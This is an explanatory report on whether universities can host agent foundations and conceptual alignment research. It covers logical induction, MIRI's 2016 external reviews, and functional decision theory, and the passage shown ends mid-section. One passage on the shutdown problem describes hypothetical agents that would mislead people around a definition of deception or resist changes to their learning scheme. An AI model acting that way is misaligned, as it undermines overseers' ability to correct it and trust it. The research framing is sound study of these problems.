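# Whether universities can host agent foundations and conceptual alignment research

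## What this research is, and what hosting it would require

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of how idealised agents reason, decide, model themselves, and keep or change their goals. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a program. AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Conceptual alignment research is the part of that effort that relies mainly on definition, argument and formal modelling rather than experiments on existing systems. It is a wider category than agent foundations, but the two overlap heavily, since most people who work on agent foundations do so because they expect it to help with alignment.

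Nearly all of this work began outside universities, in nonprofit institutes and on internet forums. Most theoretical research gets its long-term salaries and new researchers from universities, so it matters whether they can host this work and what happens to it if they do.

### Two sample questions

Take the trillionth digit of pi. An agent that has no time to compute it may still need to put a number on the statement "the trillionth digit is a 7", and one in ten seems obviously right. Standard probability theory forbids that answer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the reason in a few lines. The laws of probability include the rule

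$$\text{if } A \Rightarrow B, \text{ then } \Pr(A) \le \Pr(B).$$

If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes the reasoner certain that it is not. Either way, the reasoner cannot assign a ten per cent probability to the digit being a 7. The agent's uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement whose truth logic already settles but which the agent has not had the time or computing power to work out.

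Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial solution based on a stock market. Each statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Their criterion is that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one a computer can execute without the running time exploding) should make unlimited profit while risking only a limited sum. Suppose a reasoner kept pricing "the next digit is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader who sold one share each time would pay out a dollar about once in ten sales and keep about 40 cents a share on average, forever. Prices that meet the criterion therefore have to settle near ten cents, assuming no fast shortcut to the digits exists. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm and prove that it meets the criterion, though they call the account "theoretically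 interesting but ultimately impractical".

The other sample question is what exactly it means for a machine to defer to a person. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a toy version called the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press. The obvious solutions fail. If the designer penalises deception, the agent has a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the written definition of "deception" doesn't cover. If the designer makes the agent uncertain about what is valuable, so that it learns from people, the agent still has a reason to resist changes to the learning scheme, even when the scheme is flawed.

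In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research by how people check the work, whatever kind of thinking went into it. One of his empirical examples is an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model on insecure computer code and observed that it became misaligned. Another group can repeat the procedure or try to explain the finding away with a further experiment. Research is conceptual, on his definition, when the people judging it have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't meet this definition because physicists could test it with predictions and mathematics. Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record of judging conceptual research, with long disagreements that nobody resolves, although he adds that philosophers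 agree reasonably well on which work is good.

Carlsmith's list of conceptual research includes the logical uncertainty work, although that work consists of theorems a competent mathematician can check. The proofs can show that an algorithm satisfies the market criterion, but not whether the criterion is a good account of reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution to their problem, so they start from a list of properties that a solution should intuitively have. An academic referee can certify the proofs and still have no professional opinion on the definition, which is often the main contribution in agent foundations.

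Some conceptual work has no theorems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit theory group, has described a method in which its researchers reject a proposed training algorithm as soon as they can tell any plausible story about how it would eventually fail. This lets them discard most proposals without implementing them. ARC acknowledges that the method may miss approaches that work only because of some structure in real models.

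People disagree about how much this research matters for safe AI. Carlsmith reports meeting some who think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that counts and others who think it is irrelevant. He expects the full path to safe superintelligence to need a good deal of it, but is cautiously optimistic that researchers can automate alignment research without major conceptual advances first. This disagreement doesn't settle whether a university could host the work well.

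### Where the work grew up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did the most to establish agent foundations as a research programme. MIRI later dated its focus on the subject to 2013. In the agenda they wrote there, Soares and Fallenstein compare their goal to an early step in computer chess. Before anyone could write a good chess program, someone had to describe the game in terms of trees of possible moves and a search back through them, which Claude Shannon did in 1950. His idealised procedure was far too slow to run, but later programmers could use it to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar theory for general intelligence, and argued that where mistakes could kill people, the theory had to come before the application.

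One of their criteria for choosing problems was that a topic be "uncrowded", meaning that existing researchers were not already studying it and normal AI research might never solve it. They considered program verification crucial, for instance, but left it out because an active academic community was already working on it. Lacking an academic home was therefore close to a requirement for inclusion in the agenda, so it is not surprising that the resulting problems don't fit neatly into a department.

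(Usage of the term has never been strict. Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a page on a personal wiki, notes that the original agenda used it for all of MIRI's work at the time, including error tolerance and the learning of human values. The questions about decision theory, logical uncertainty and self-reference form a narrower core.)

Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a public web forum, and on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site that MIRI ran for specialists. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI Alignment Forum* dates the smaller site to around 2015 and cites a welcome post from March of that year. But Habryka (2018) says in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that MIRI had maintained the site for two years, which is hard to reconcile with the date of the welcome post. In October 2018 the LessWrong team replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum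 with the AI Alignment Forum. Every post there also appears on LessWrong, and existing members can promote good LessWrong posts to the AI Alignment Forum.

In a passage quoted in the EA Forum entry, the founders of the AI Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that a forum offered faster and more comprehensive peer review. According to the Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, between 50 and 100 members could post without review. Anyone else could submit a piece, which appeared on LessWrong immediately. The Alignment Forum would tell them within three days whether it had accepted the piece, and would give at least one sentence of explanation if it had not. Readers also sorted the posts by voting. By then, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts.

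This gets researchers criticism faster than a journal, where a first decision commonly takes months, but it produces almost nothing that a university committee knows how to count. It also left the training of newcomers largely to chance. A researcher who writes as adamShimi complained in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) that the conceptual side relied on the few people who had struggled through the Forum on their own. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, an independent researcher who began in 2022 compares the project's stage and scope to the start of a PhD, except that there was no PhD programme.

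MIRI, which started the programme, meanwhile moved away from it. Its main focus in 2017–2020 was a more engineering-heavy line of alignment research, and it later made policy and public communication its priority. MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. Academic reviewers had assessed several of MIRI's papers in 2016, and by the time the team left, the programme was acquiring conferences. It eventually gained a new journal of its own.

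### How a university sustains a field

In this report, a university hosts a line of research if it sustains the work in the usual ways, through academic posts, doctoral training, credit for publications, and grants. A visiting fellowship or seminar series falls well short of that.

Posts come first because the rest depends on them. In the American system, a department hires an assistant professor for a probationary period, usually about six years, and then decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent post. It bases the decision on publications, grants, teaching and confidential letters from established scholars at other universities. A candidate who is denied tenure normally has to leave. Other countries use different timetables and titles, but they also commonly require a probationary period before a permanent post. Tenure gives researchers the freedom to spend ten years on a question that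 nobody else likes, but to get it they must first spend about six years producing work that other scholars in the field will praise.

A field continues by training doctoral students. A professor takes on students, pays them from a grant or the department's teaching budget, and spends several years teaching them which problems are worth working on and what a good answer looks like. Some of them become professors elsewhere and do the same. This can carry a field through a generation of thin funding, but a field won't last long if every newcomer has to learn it alone.

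Departments judge all this by publications. An editor or a conference committee sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Philosophy and mathematics departments look to journals, while computer science departments give at least as much weight to a small number of selective conferences, and much less to the workshops that run alongside them. Part of adamShimi's complaint was that, as far as he knew, the main machine learning venues almost never published conceptual alignment research, and the workshops that did take some of it did not help anyone get a job or tenure. He quotes a more optimistic colleague, Ryan Carey, who thought safety papers were getting into good venues more and more easily, but still named the logical induction paper as an example of something "very hard to publish". This is testimony from two people in 2021, not a survey,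 but even the more optimistic of them agreed that some of this work was hard to publish.

Grants pay for students, junior researchers and time away from teaching. A public agency typically sends each proposal to researchers in the relevant field, who score it against the others. A private foundation can decide without this review. Foundation grants are often soft money, meaning time-limited outside funding for posts that the university has not promised to continue. A university can use this money to build a large research group in a couple of years, but the group can disappear about as quickly if the funding ends.

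People who doubt that universities can host agent foundations and conceptual alignment research usually suspect one or more of four obstacles:

- Publication norms: referees expect experiments, theorems in a known area or a contribution to an existing debate, and much of this work offers a new definition together with an argument that it is the right one.
- Tenure incentives: a junior academic has a few years to build a record that outside letter-writers will recognise, and foundational questions may yield nothing publishable in that time.
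- Grant review: the peers who score a proposal come from established fields and may see neither the importance of the problem nor a credible way to make progress on it.
- Lack of a home discipline: no single department has standards that cover the whole subject, so each department can reasonably regard it as somebody else's.

*Announcing ILIAD*, the notice for a 2024 conference on theoretical alignment, describes agent foundations as drawing on theoretical economics, decision theory, Bayesian epistemology, logic and game theory, which belong to at least three departments. A researcher can usually have only one home discipline, and its standards decide their hiring, promotion and teaching. Disciplines do change their boundaries, however, sometimes to their detriment. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) writes that mathematics marginalised itself by labelling cryptography,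 computational complexity, numerical analysis and mathematical statistics as other people's subjects, and he hopes his colleagues will not repeat the mistake with AI safety. But cryptography and complexity theory still found a secure place in universities, mostly in computer science.

### Five tests

The answers to five questions determine whether a university is really hosting the work, and the same questions apply to an institute, a single professor or a grant programme.

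One test of hosting is whether the university has lasting posts, meaning posts it has committed to paying for after the current grant or donation runs out. The number of people in the building on a given day is weak evidence of this.

To host this research, a university would need to train doctoral students in it. The students would need to write their theses on these questions, under a supervisor who can judge the answers. Students who work on something else and read the Alignment Forum in their spare time would not count.

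The publications have to count in the author's home discipline. The department that decides on the author's promotion has to give credit for a paper, and publication in a refereed venue doesn't guarantee that it will.

Hosting this research would require funding to come through ordinary channels. If one or two sympathetic donors fund every salary, they are sustaining the field, and the university is only providing an address and a payroll.

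The hardest test to apply is whether the original questions survive or are replaced by ones the discipline already liked, because replacement can look exactly like success. Levine's survey contains a good example. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each follows a rule called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that the two programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, as one might expect. The theorem turns a proof of one statement into a proof of another, and Levine poses the open problem of how many symbols the shortest version of the second proof might need if the first has *k* symbols.

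A logician could solve that, publish it in a logic journal and earn tenure for it without thinking about artificial agents. Levine connects the problem to agents by asking how long a proof two FairBots must be able to search for before they cooperate. If the logician's students care only about proof lengths and not about that connection, they will be doing logic and no longer agent foundations.

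## What academic reviewers made of MIRI's papers in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project run by staff from the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, had to decide how much money to give MIRI. Its staff had been talking to MIRI for years and still found the research hard to judge. The work often fell outside any academic subfield, and few people clearly had the background to assess it. Open Philanthropy therefore commissioned reviews from academics, asked its own technical advisers for more, and published most of them. Referee reports normally stay private, so these reviews are a rare record of what computer scientists thought of agent foundations papers when asked to read a few closely.

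### Who read what

MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. The choice leaned towards newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request, because a larger grant would have gone largely on hiring. The five were:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), on software that proves theorems about software like itself. It had already appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving. One outside reviewer read it, because people with the right background were hard to find.
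- *Inductive Coherence* (2016), on giving mathematical statements probabilities that respect the logical relations between them. It had two outside reviewers.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), on predicting the results of computations when the answers take longer and longer to arrive. It also had two.
- *Optimal Predictors* (Kosoy, 2015), an unpublished draft on a Bayesian notion of approximation algorithms, again with two.
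- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. No outsider reviewed it.

Seven of the outside reviewers were computer science professors and one was a graduate student. (The paper-by-paper counts add up to seven outside reviews, not eight, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the difference.) Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also reviewed each of the written papers. The advisers had their own views about what safety research should look like. As MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant, all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda much closer to ordinary machine learning than MIRI's.

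Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. He and Christiano also reviewed logical induction after MIRI presented it to them. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant MIRI's agenda was to making advanced AI safer, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. It asked the outside academics only about progress. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces the email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the arrangement. The academics would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how novel the results were, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved our understanding of reasoning under deductive limitations. Someone reasoning under these limitations can't work out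 every logical consequence of what they know. Beckstead excluded significance for AI risk from the academics' review and left it to the advisers, who would also judge how far each paper advanced MIRI's agenda on MIRI's own terms.

The professors' reviews therefore provide evidence about whether MIRI was doing good computer science, but almost none about whether that work would help anyone build safe AI.

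### What the outside reviewers found

The theorem-proving paper did best with reviewers. It addresses a program that updates itself and needs a proof that the new version is safe, when the new version will need the same assurance about its own successor. Gödel's incompleteness theorems seem to rule this out, since a strong enough consistent logical system can't prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar use a series of systems, each weaker than the last. A system that assumes that *n* + 1 extremely large infinite sets exist can accept the conclusions of a system that assumes only *n* of them, which can accept those of one that assumes *n* − 1, and so on. They built this into HOL, a logic used for machine-checked proofs.

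In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer thought universities could train a few more each year but mostly spent those resources on more fashionable topics. The reviewer called the paper an important milestone and exceptionally well written, but noted that nobody had yet used the method on an actual self-updating program.

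*Inductive Coherence* got weaker reviews. One reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason why the properties they guaranteed were the right ones to want. The algorithm's running time was double-exponential, far too slow for any real computer. Its estimates eventually settled on a probability, but someone who had to stop early would probably have no way of knowing how close they were. The reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but, after glancing at two or three other MIRI papers, concluded that the authors were smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities". The other outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples where the new method gave sensible probabilities and older ones didn't.

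These objections are mostly about the definition rather than the proofs. The first reviewer gave five numbered reasons to doubt that the definition was useful.

The delayed-answers paper did worst. One reviewer found several problems in the proof of a central lemma and said that the validity of the results could not be established, though the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort. The reviewer listed existing work on delayed feedback, some of which MIRI had missed, and thought its standard framework would have served perfectly well. The reviewer also thought it close to self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question came from a shortage of it. The two reviewers differed by a factor of ten or more on how hard the work was. The first estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write up a correct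 argument, while the other said that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in "a day or two".

Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. Soares disputed that MIRI could have used a standard forecasting method, which weights several prediction rules by their past records. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a whole batch of outcomes will be ones or zeros, the batches get longer and longer, and the forecaster sees nothing until a batch is over. After a long batch of ones, the rule "always predict one" has an excellent record, so the standard method gives it a high weight, even though the next batch depends on another coin toss. The paper included an example of this type to show why the method fails. The reviewer seems to have missed something here, but this doesn't affect the complaints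 about the proof or the neglected literature.

### The verdict and the money

Open Philanthropy summarised the reviewers' view of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It made an exception for the theorem-proving paper and reported that opinions of *Optimal Predictors* were very mixed.

It also asked the advisers how much research the papers amounted to altogether. It paraphrased their answer as about what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. This comparison came from a conversation with the advisers, not from the professors. It doesn't measure MIRI's whole output, because it covers only a selection of papers by mostly recent hires and leaves out the one Soares expected academics to like best, on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory.

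The word "unsupervised" matters to the question of hosting because the advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive over the same period. The review of the delayed-answers paper suggests why. A supervisor in online learning would have known the literature and the usual notation, and would probably have caught the gaps in the proof. A good department would have fixed the notation, which Soares admitted was more unusual than it needed to be because he and his colleagues "aren't natives to this subfield".

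The advisers also generally doubted that solving the problems in the agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI, and some who thought it could help expected progress to be difficult. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano was the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he had thought about such problems the longest, though he may also have collaborated with MIRI on some of its older work.

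Judgments of technical quality and relevance differed most clearly on the theorem-proving paper. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected real AI systems to reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. Soares replied that he didn't expect AI systems to be theorem provers either. He used logic because it was the simplest available setting for studying a reasoner with limited time, and he thought that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that wouldn't work, it probably won't work well either. He thought they mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI came first. A computer science referee has no special expertise on either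 question.

MIRI's annual budget was then about $2 million. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, but instead recommended $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It recommended the grant mainly for reasons other than the research itself. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI early and in detail, and with getting other people to work on it. It also thought MIRI's staff deserved something for the time they had spent on the review, was unsure of its own assessment, and thought MIRI less likely than most groups to get money from traditional sources.

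The grant was similar in size to what Open Philanthropy expected to give its stronger academic grantees, but Open Philanthropy warned readers not to infer that MIRI's research was as valuable as theirs. One of its reservations was that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia.

### MIRI's prediction

Before the reviews came in, MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be so whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares also gave odds for each paper, with the disclaimer that he hadn't thought hard about them. These are his odds for the outside reviewers:

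| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Apparently correct, poorly motivated |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Easy, with gaps in the proofs |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

If a negative review was likely whether or not MIRI had made progress, it is only weak evidence of which was true. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewers would be unimpressed 80 per cent of the time if MIRI had made real progress and 95 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Someone who initially gave real progress a 50 per cent chance should lower that only to about 46 per cent after reading an unimpressed review, but raise it to 80 per cent after reading an admiring one. So even if MIRI was right about its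 reviewers, outsiders could still assess the work, but they would learn far more from a rare admiring review than from the many unimpressed ones.

The prediction was only moderately accurate in its details. Soares correctly expected complaints that the delayed-answers paper ignored standard simplifications. He gave the theorem-proving paper only a 10 per cent chance of a good reception, but it was well received. He wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer thought they had found several. MIRI was right to say that the reviews mostly matched his predictions and that he had made them with low confidence.

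Lack of time explains some of the criticisms better than others. Soares considered *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* to be a single result. *Inductive Coherence* shows how to respect logical relations, so that two statements known to exclude each other never have probabilities adding up to more than one. *Asymptotic Convergence* shows how to learn from frequencies, so that a distant digit of pi is considered as likely to be a 5 as a 3. Soares was interested in the fact that the simplest ways of doing these two things didn't work together. Each review dealt with only one paper, so a reviewer could easily have missed a point that depended on both.

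But a longer conversation would not have closed a gap in a proof or made a double-exponential algorithm faster. More time did not persuade everyone either. Dewey had 100 hours and many conversations with MIRI, but Open Philanthropy, whose judgement he helped form, remained unconvinced that the research was valuable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, raised a more serious difficulty in comments that Soares attached to his replies. He expected the techniques that would eventually matter for safe AI to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. Any reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would think they could have come up with them. He saw difficult proofs as a sign that researchers were still confused. If he was right, it was a mistake to ask the outside reviewers how long a graduate student would need to get the same results, because that measures how hard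 the proof is, not how hard it was to find the question.

This is a fair criticism of one item on the review form, but a poor defence against all of them, because a pointless theorem can also have an easy proof. Novelty and significance were separate items on the form, and the reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* complained mainly about its significance. MIRI's best reply was to produce a result whose significance an outsider could see, and it believed it already had one.

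### How logical induction works

MIRI said that the two papers its reviewers had disliked led directly to logical induction, a market-based account of reasoning about unproved mathematics. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) builds logical induction from four components.

1. **Prices.** Each day the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 dollar, which is also its probability, for a share in every statement of some formal language.
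2. **Proofs.** In the background a slow process, like a theorem prover, keeps adding to a list of statements it has established. The reasoner's job is to get its prices right before the proofs arrive.
3. **Traders.** A trader is a strategy that looks at the prices and decides what to buy and sell. It has to be a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time. Its orders must also vary smoothly with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the size of an order.
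4. **Exploitation.** A trader's worth depends on which statements are true, and nobody knows all of that yet. So on each day one works out its worth under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the proofs so far:

$$\text{worth} = \text{cash} + \sum_{\phi} (\text{shares held in } \phi) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi \text{ is true} \\ 0 & \text{if } \phi \text{ is false.} \end{cases}$$

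The trader exploits the market if, over time, these figures have no upper limit but never drop below some fixed floor. "Bounded risk" refers to this floor. Without it, a trader who kept doubling the stakes might count as having exploited a sensible market. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader of the permitted kind exploits its prices.

Suppose, for example, that a program takes a long time to run and can print only one number. The market charges 60 cents each for "it will print 0" and "it will print 1", and a trader sells one share of each, collecting $1.20. Until someone proves that the two statements can't both be true, the calculation has to allow for both being true, which would leave the trader owing $2 and down 80 cents. After that proof, the trader can owe at most $1 and is ahead by at least 20 cents, whatever the program prints.

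Now suppose a new program of this kind appears every day and the market always misprices its pair in the same way. A trader who waits for each proof before selling the next pair never risks more than 80 cents and makes at least 20 cents each time, forever. That is exploitation, so a market that meets the criterion can't keep mispricing the pairs. Its prices for each pair must eventually total about a dollar or less when the pair first appears, before anyone has proved anything about that particular program.

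A similar argument shows that prices settle down. If the price of a statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60.

The main theorem is that a computable reasoner can withstand every such trader, which isn't obvious. Garrabrant and colleagues explain in the full paper that for any single trader, one can find prices at which it doesn't trade. This relies on the requirement that a trader's orders change smoothly as prices change. A trader that bought a share at any price up to 50 cents and sold one at any higher price would trade at every price. If its orders change smoothly, there is a price in between at which it orders nothing, unless it would buy even at a dollar or sell even for nothing, and those trades can't make money. The algorithm combines the traders into one, adds more of them each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader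 can't trade profitably.

Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that people have wanted from this kind of reasoner, some of which philosophers proposed decades earlier. They designed the algorithm so that a computer can run it and no fast trader can exploit it. The other ten properties follow from these two, including making sensible statistical guesses about digits of pi and trusting that its later opinions will be better than its present ones.

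This largely answers the reviewer who had asked why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones. The new criterion also comes from only slightly changing an argument that academics already knew. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended ordinary probability theory by showing that anyone who breaks its rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose. But a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the bettor doesn't can also make a Dutch book, so only a bettor who knew all of logic would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the reasoner be safe from fast bookmakers in the long run.

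The complaints about practicality still apply. The algorithm uses resources inefficiently, and most of its guarantees hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that might take.

### The 2017 grant and where the result appeared

Open Philanthropy had planned a more thorough reassessment after two years, but it acted sooner. In 2017 it recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, or $1.25 million a year, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The most important new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. The machine learning community generally regarded the reviewer as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made several other grants in the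 area by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy's advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical that the research was valuable, but it now saw a more robust case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Someone who took MIRI's prediction seriously should have reacted to an admiring review in roughly this way. However, this was only one review, and the anonymous reviewer's interest in AI safety was part of the reason for listening to them.

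A private foundation could multiply a grant because one expert was enthusiastic and there was a small chance of a large benefit, but a university appointments committee would want several letters and would ask where the paper had appeared. The July 2017 version was published in the proceedings of TARK, a refereed conference on rationality and knowledge that attracts computer scientists, economists and philosophers. Its title uses a phrase that logicians and philosophers would recognise, and it discusses related work in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. But it leaves out the proofs for lack of space. They are in the full preprint, which is more than 120 pages long.

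MIRI's *Revisions*, an incomplete list of papers it edited after release, has four preprint versions of the full logical induction paper, the last from December 2017, and a technical report for an abridged version. It gives no journal for either. By contrast, it shows that a paper on functional decision theory went from a 2017 workshop to *The Journal of Philosophy*. Logical induction passed peer review in a shortened form, which is real academic acceptance, but it's an awkward item on a CV for a mathematics or philosophy department that hires on journal articles.

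### What MIRI did next

Soares had told the reviewers that MIRI expected to have more effect by working on questions that didn't suit computer science's established methods. He said this work was being done at a nonprofit partly because the problems were "often an awkward fit for academia". MIRI had already begun a second agenda, closer to machine learning, in May 2016, and MIRI soon moved further from academic practice.

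According to the wiki page *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI made its research "nondisclosed by default" in 2018, meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless it decided to release them. Shlegeris uses the same phrase for most of his technical work there in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. MIRI still published some work, including *Embedded Agency*, a long paper by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on agents that are part of the world they reason about, which MIRI lists as first appearing in February 2019.

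Secrecy can be justified if a result might help someone build dangerous AI, but academics need to disclose their work to advance. A doctoral student needs a thesis that examiners can read, and a candidate for tenure needs work that outside academics can endorse. The 2016 review had already shown this problem on a small scale, because the seven professors never saw the result MIRI was proudest of, which was confidential at the time.

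MIRI later shifted to policy, and its Agent Foundations team left in 2024. This left the programme, once an alternative to a university department, without backing from either MIRI or a department.

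## Decision theory and the shutdown problem in philosophy journals

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, was the part of MIRI's programme that best fit an existing academic field. Philosophers had published on it for decades, and they accept thought experiments and axioms as evidence, so a referee was unlikely to reject a paper for lacking an experiment. Two questions from the forums reached philosophy journals: how to choose when somebody can predict your choice, and how to design an agent that lets people switch it off.

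### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version with a fallible predictor. An agent can see $1,000 in an open box. Beside it is a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already guessed what she will do, and put the million in the closed box only if the guess was that she would leave the $1,000 behind. On average, the two choices pay:

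$$\text{closed box only: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

But the predictor has left, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes. If *p* is the probability that the closed box is full, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is, and whatever the prediction was.

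Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news. If the agent learned that she had taken only the closed box, she would be 99 per cent sure of getting $1 million, so under EDT she takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best effects. Her choice has no effect on the contents of the closed box, so under CDT she takes both. The predictor has usually predicted this and left the closed box empty, so she usually gets only $1,000.

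EDT has trouble with a different case. In a hypothetical world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. If she follows EDT, she doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't lower her risk of cancer. If she follows CDT, she smokes and is $1,000 better off.

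Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one rule that recommends taking one box and also recommends smoking. In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. Two working calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, the agent's decision matches the prediction because the predictor has a working model of her reasoning. So when she imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor expected this and left the closed box empty. But the lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so she imagines the same risk of cancer whether she smokes or not.

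| Theory | What the agent considers | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | What she would learn from doing the act | One box | Doesn't smoke |
| CDT | What the act would bring about | Both boxes | Smokes |
| FDT | What would follow if her decision procedure chose the act | One box | Smokes |

Defenders of CDT commonly reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. A predictor could also reward people who always pick the alphabetically first option, but nobody would take that as a reason to choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabet game rewards a particular way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

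### One rejection and one acceptance

A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. One referee, Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, had recommended letting them resubmit after major revisions. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his reports, but he made an exception in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory "has a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy".

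Schwarz separates his reasons for thinking FDT is wrong from his reasons for not recommending the paper. His main example of a wrong answer is blackmail. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. You are certain you will never be in this position again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers who are good at predicting people rarely bother with those who refuse. Schwarz considers this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits he can't prove that FDT's answer is wrong from premises both sides accept.

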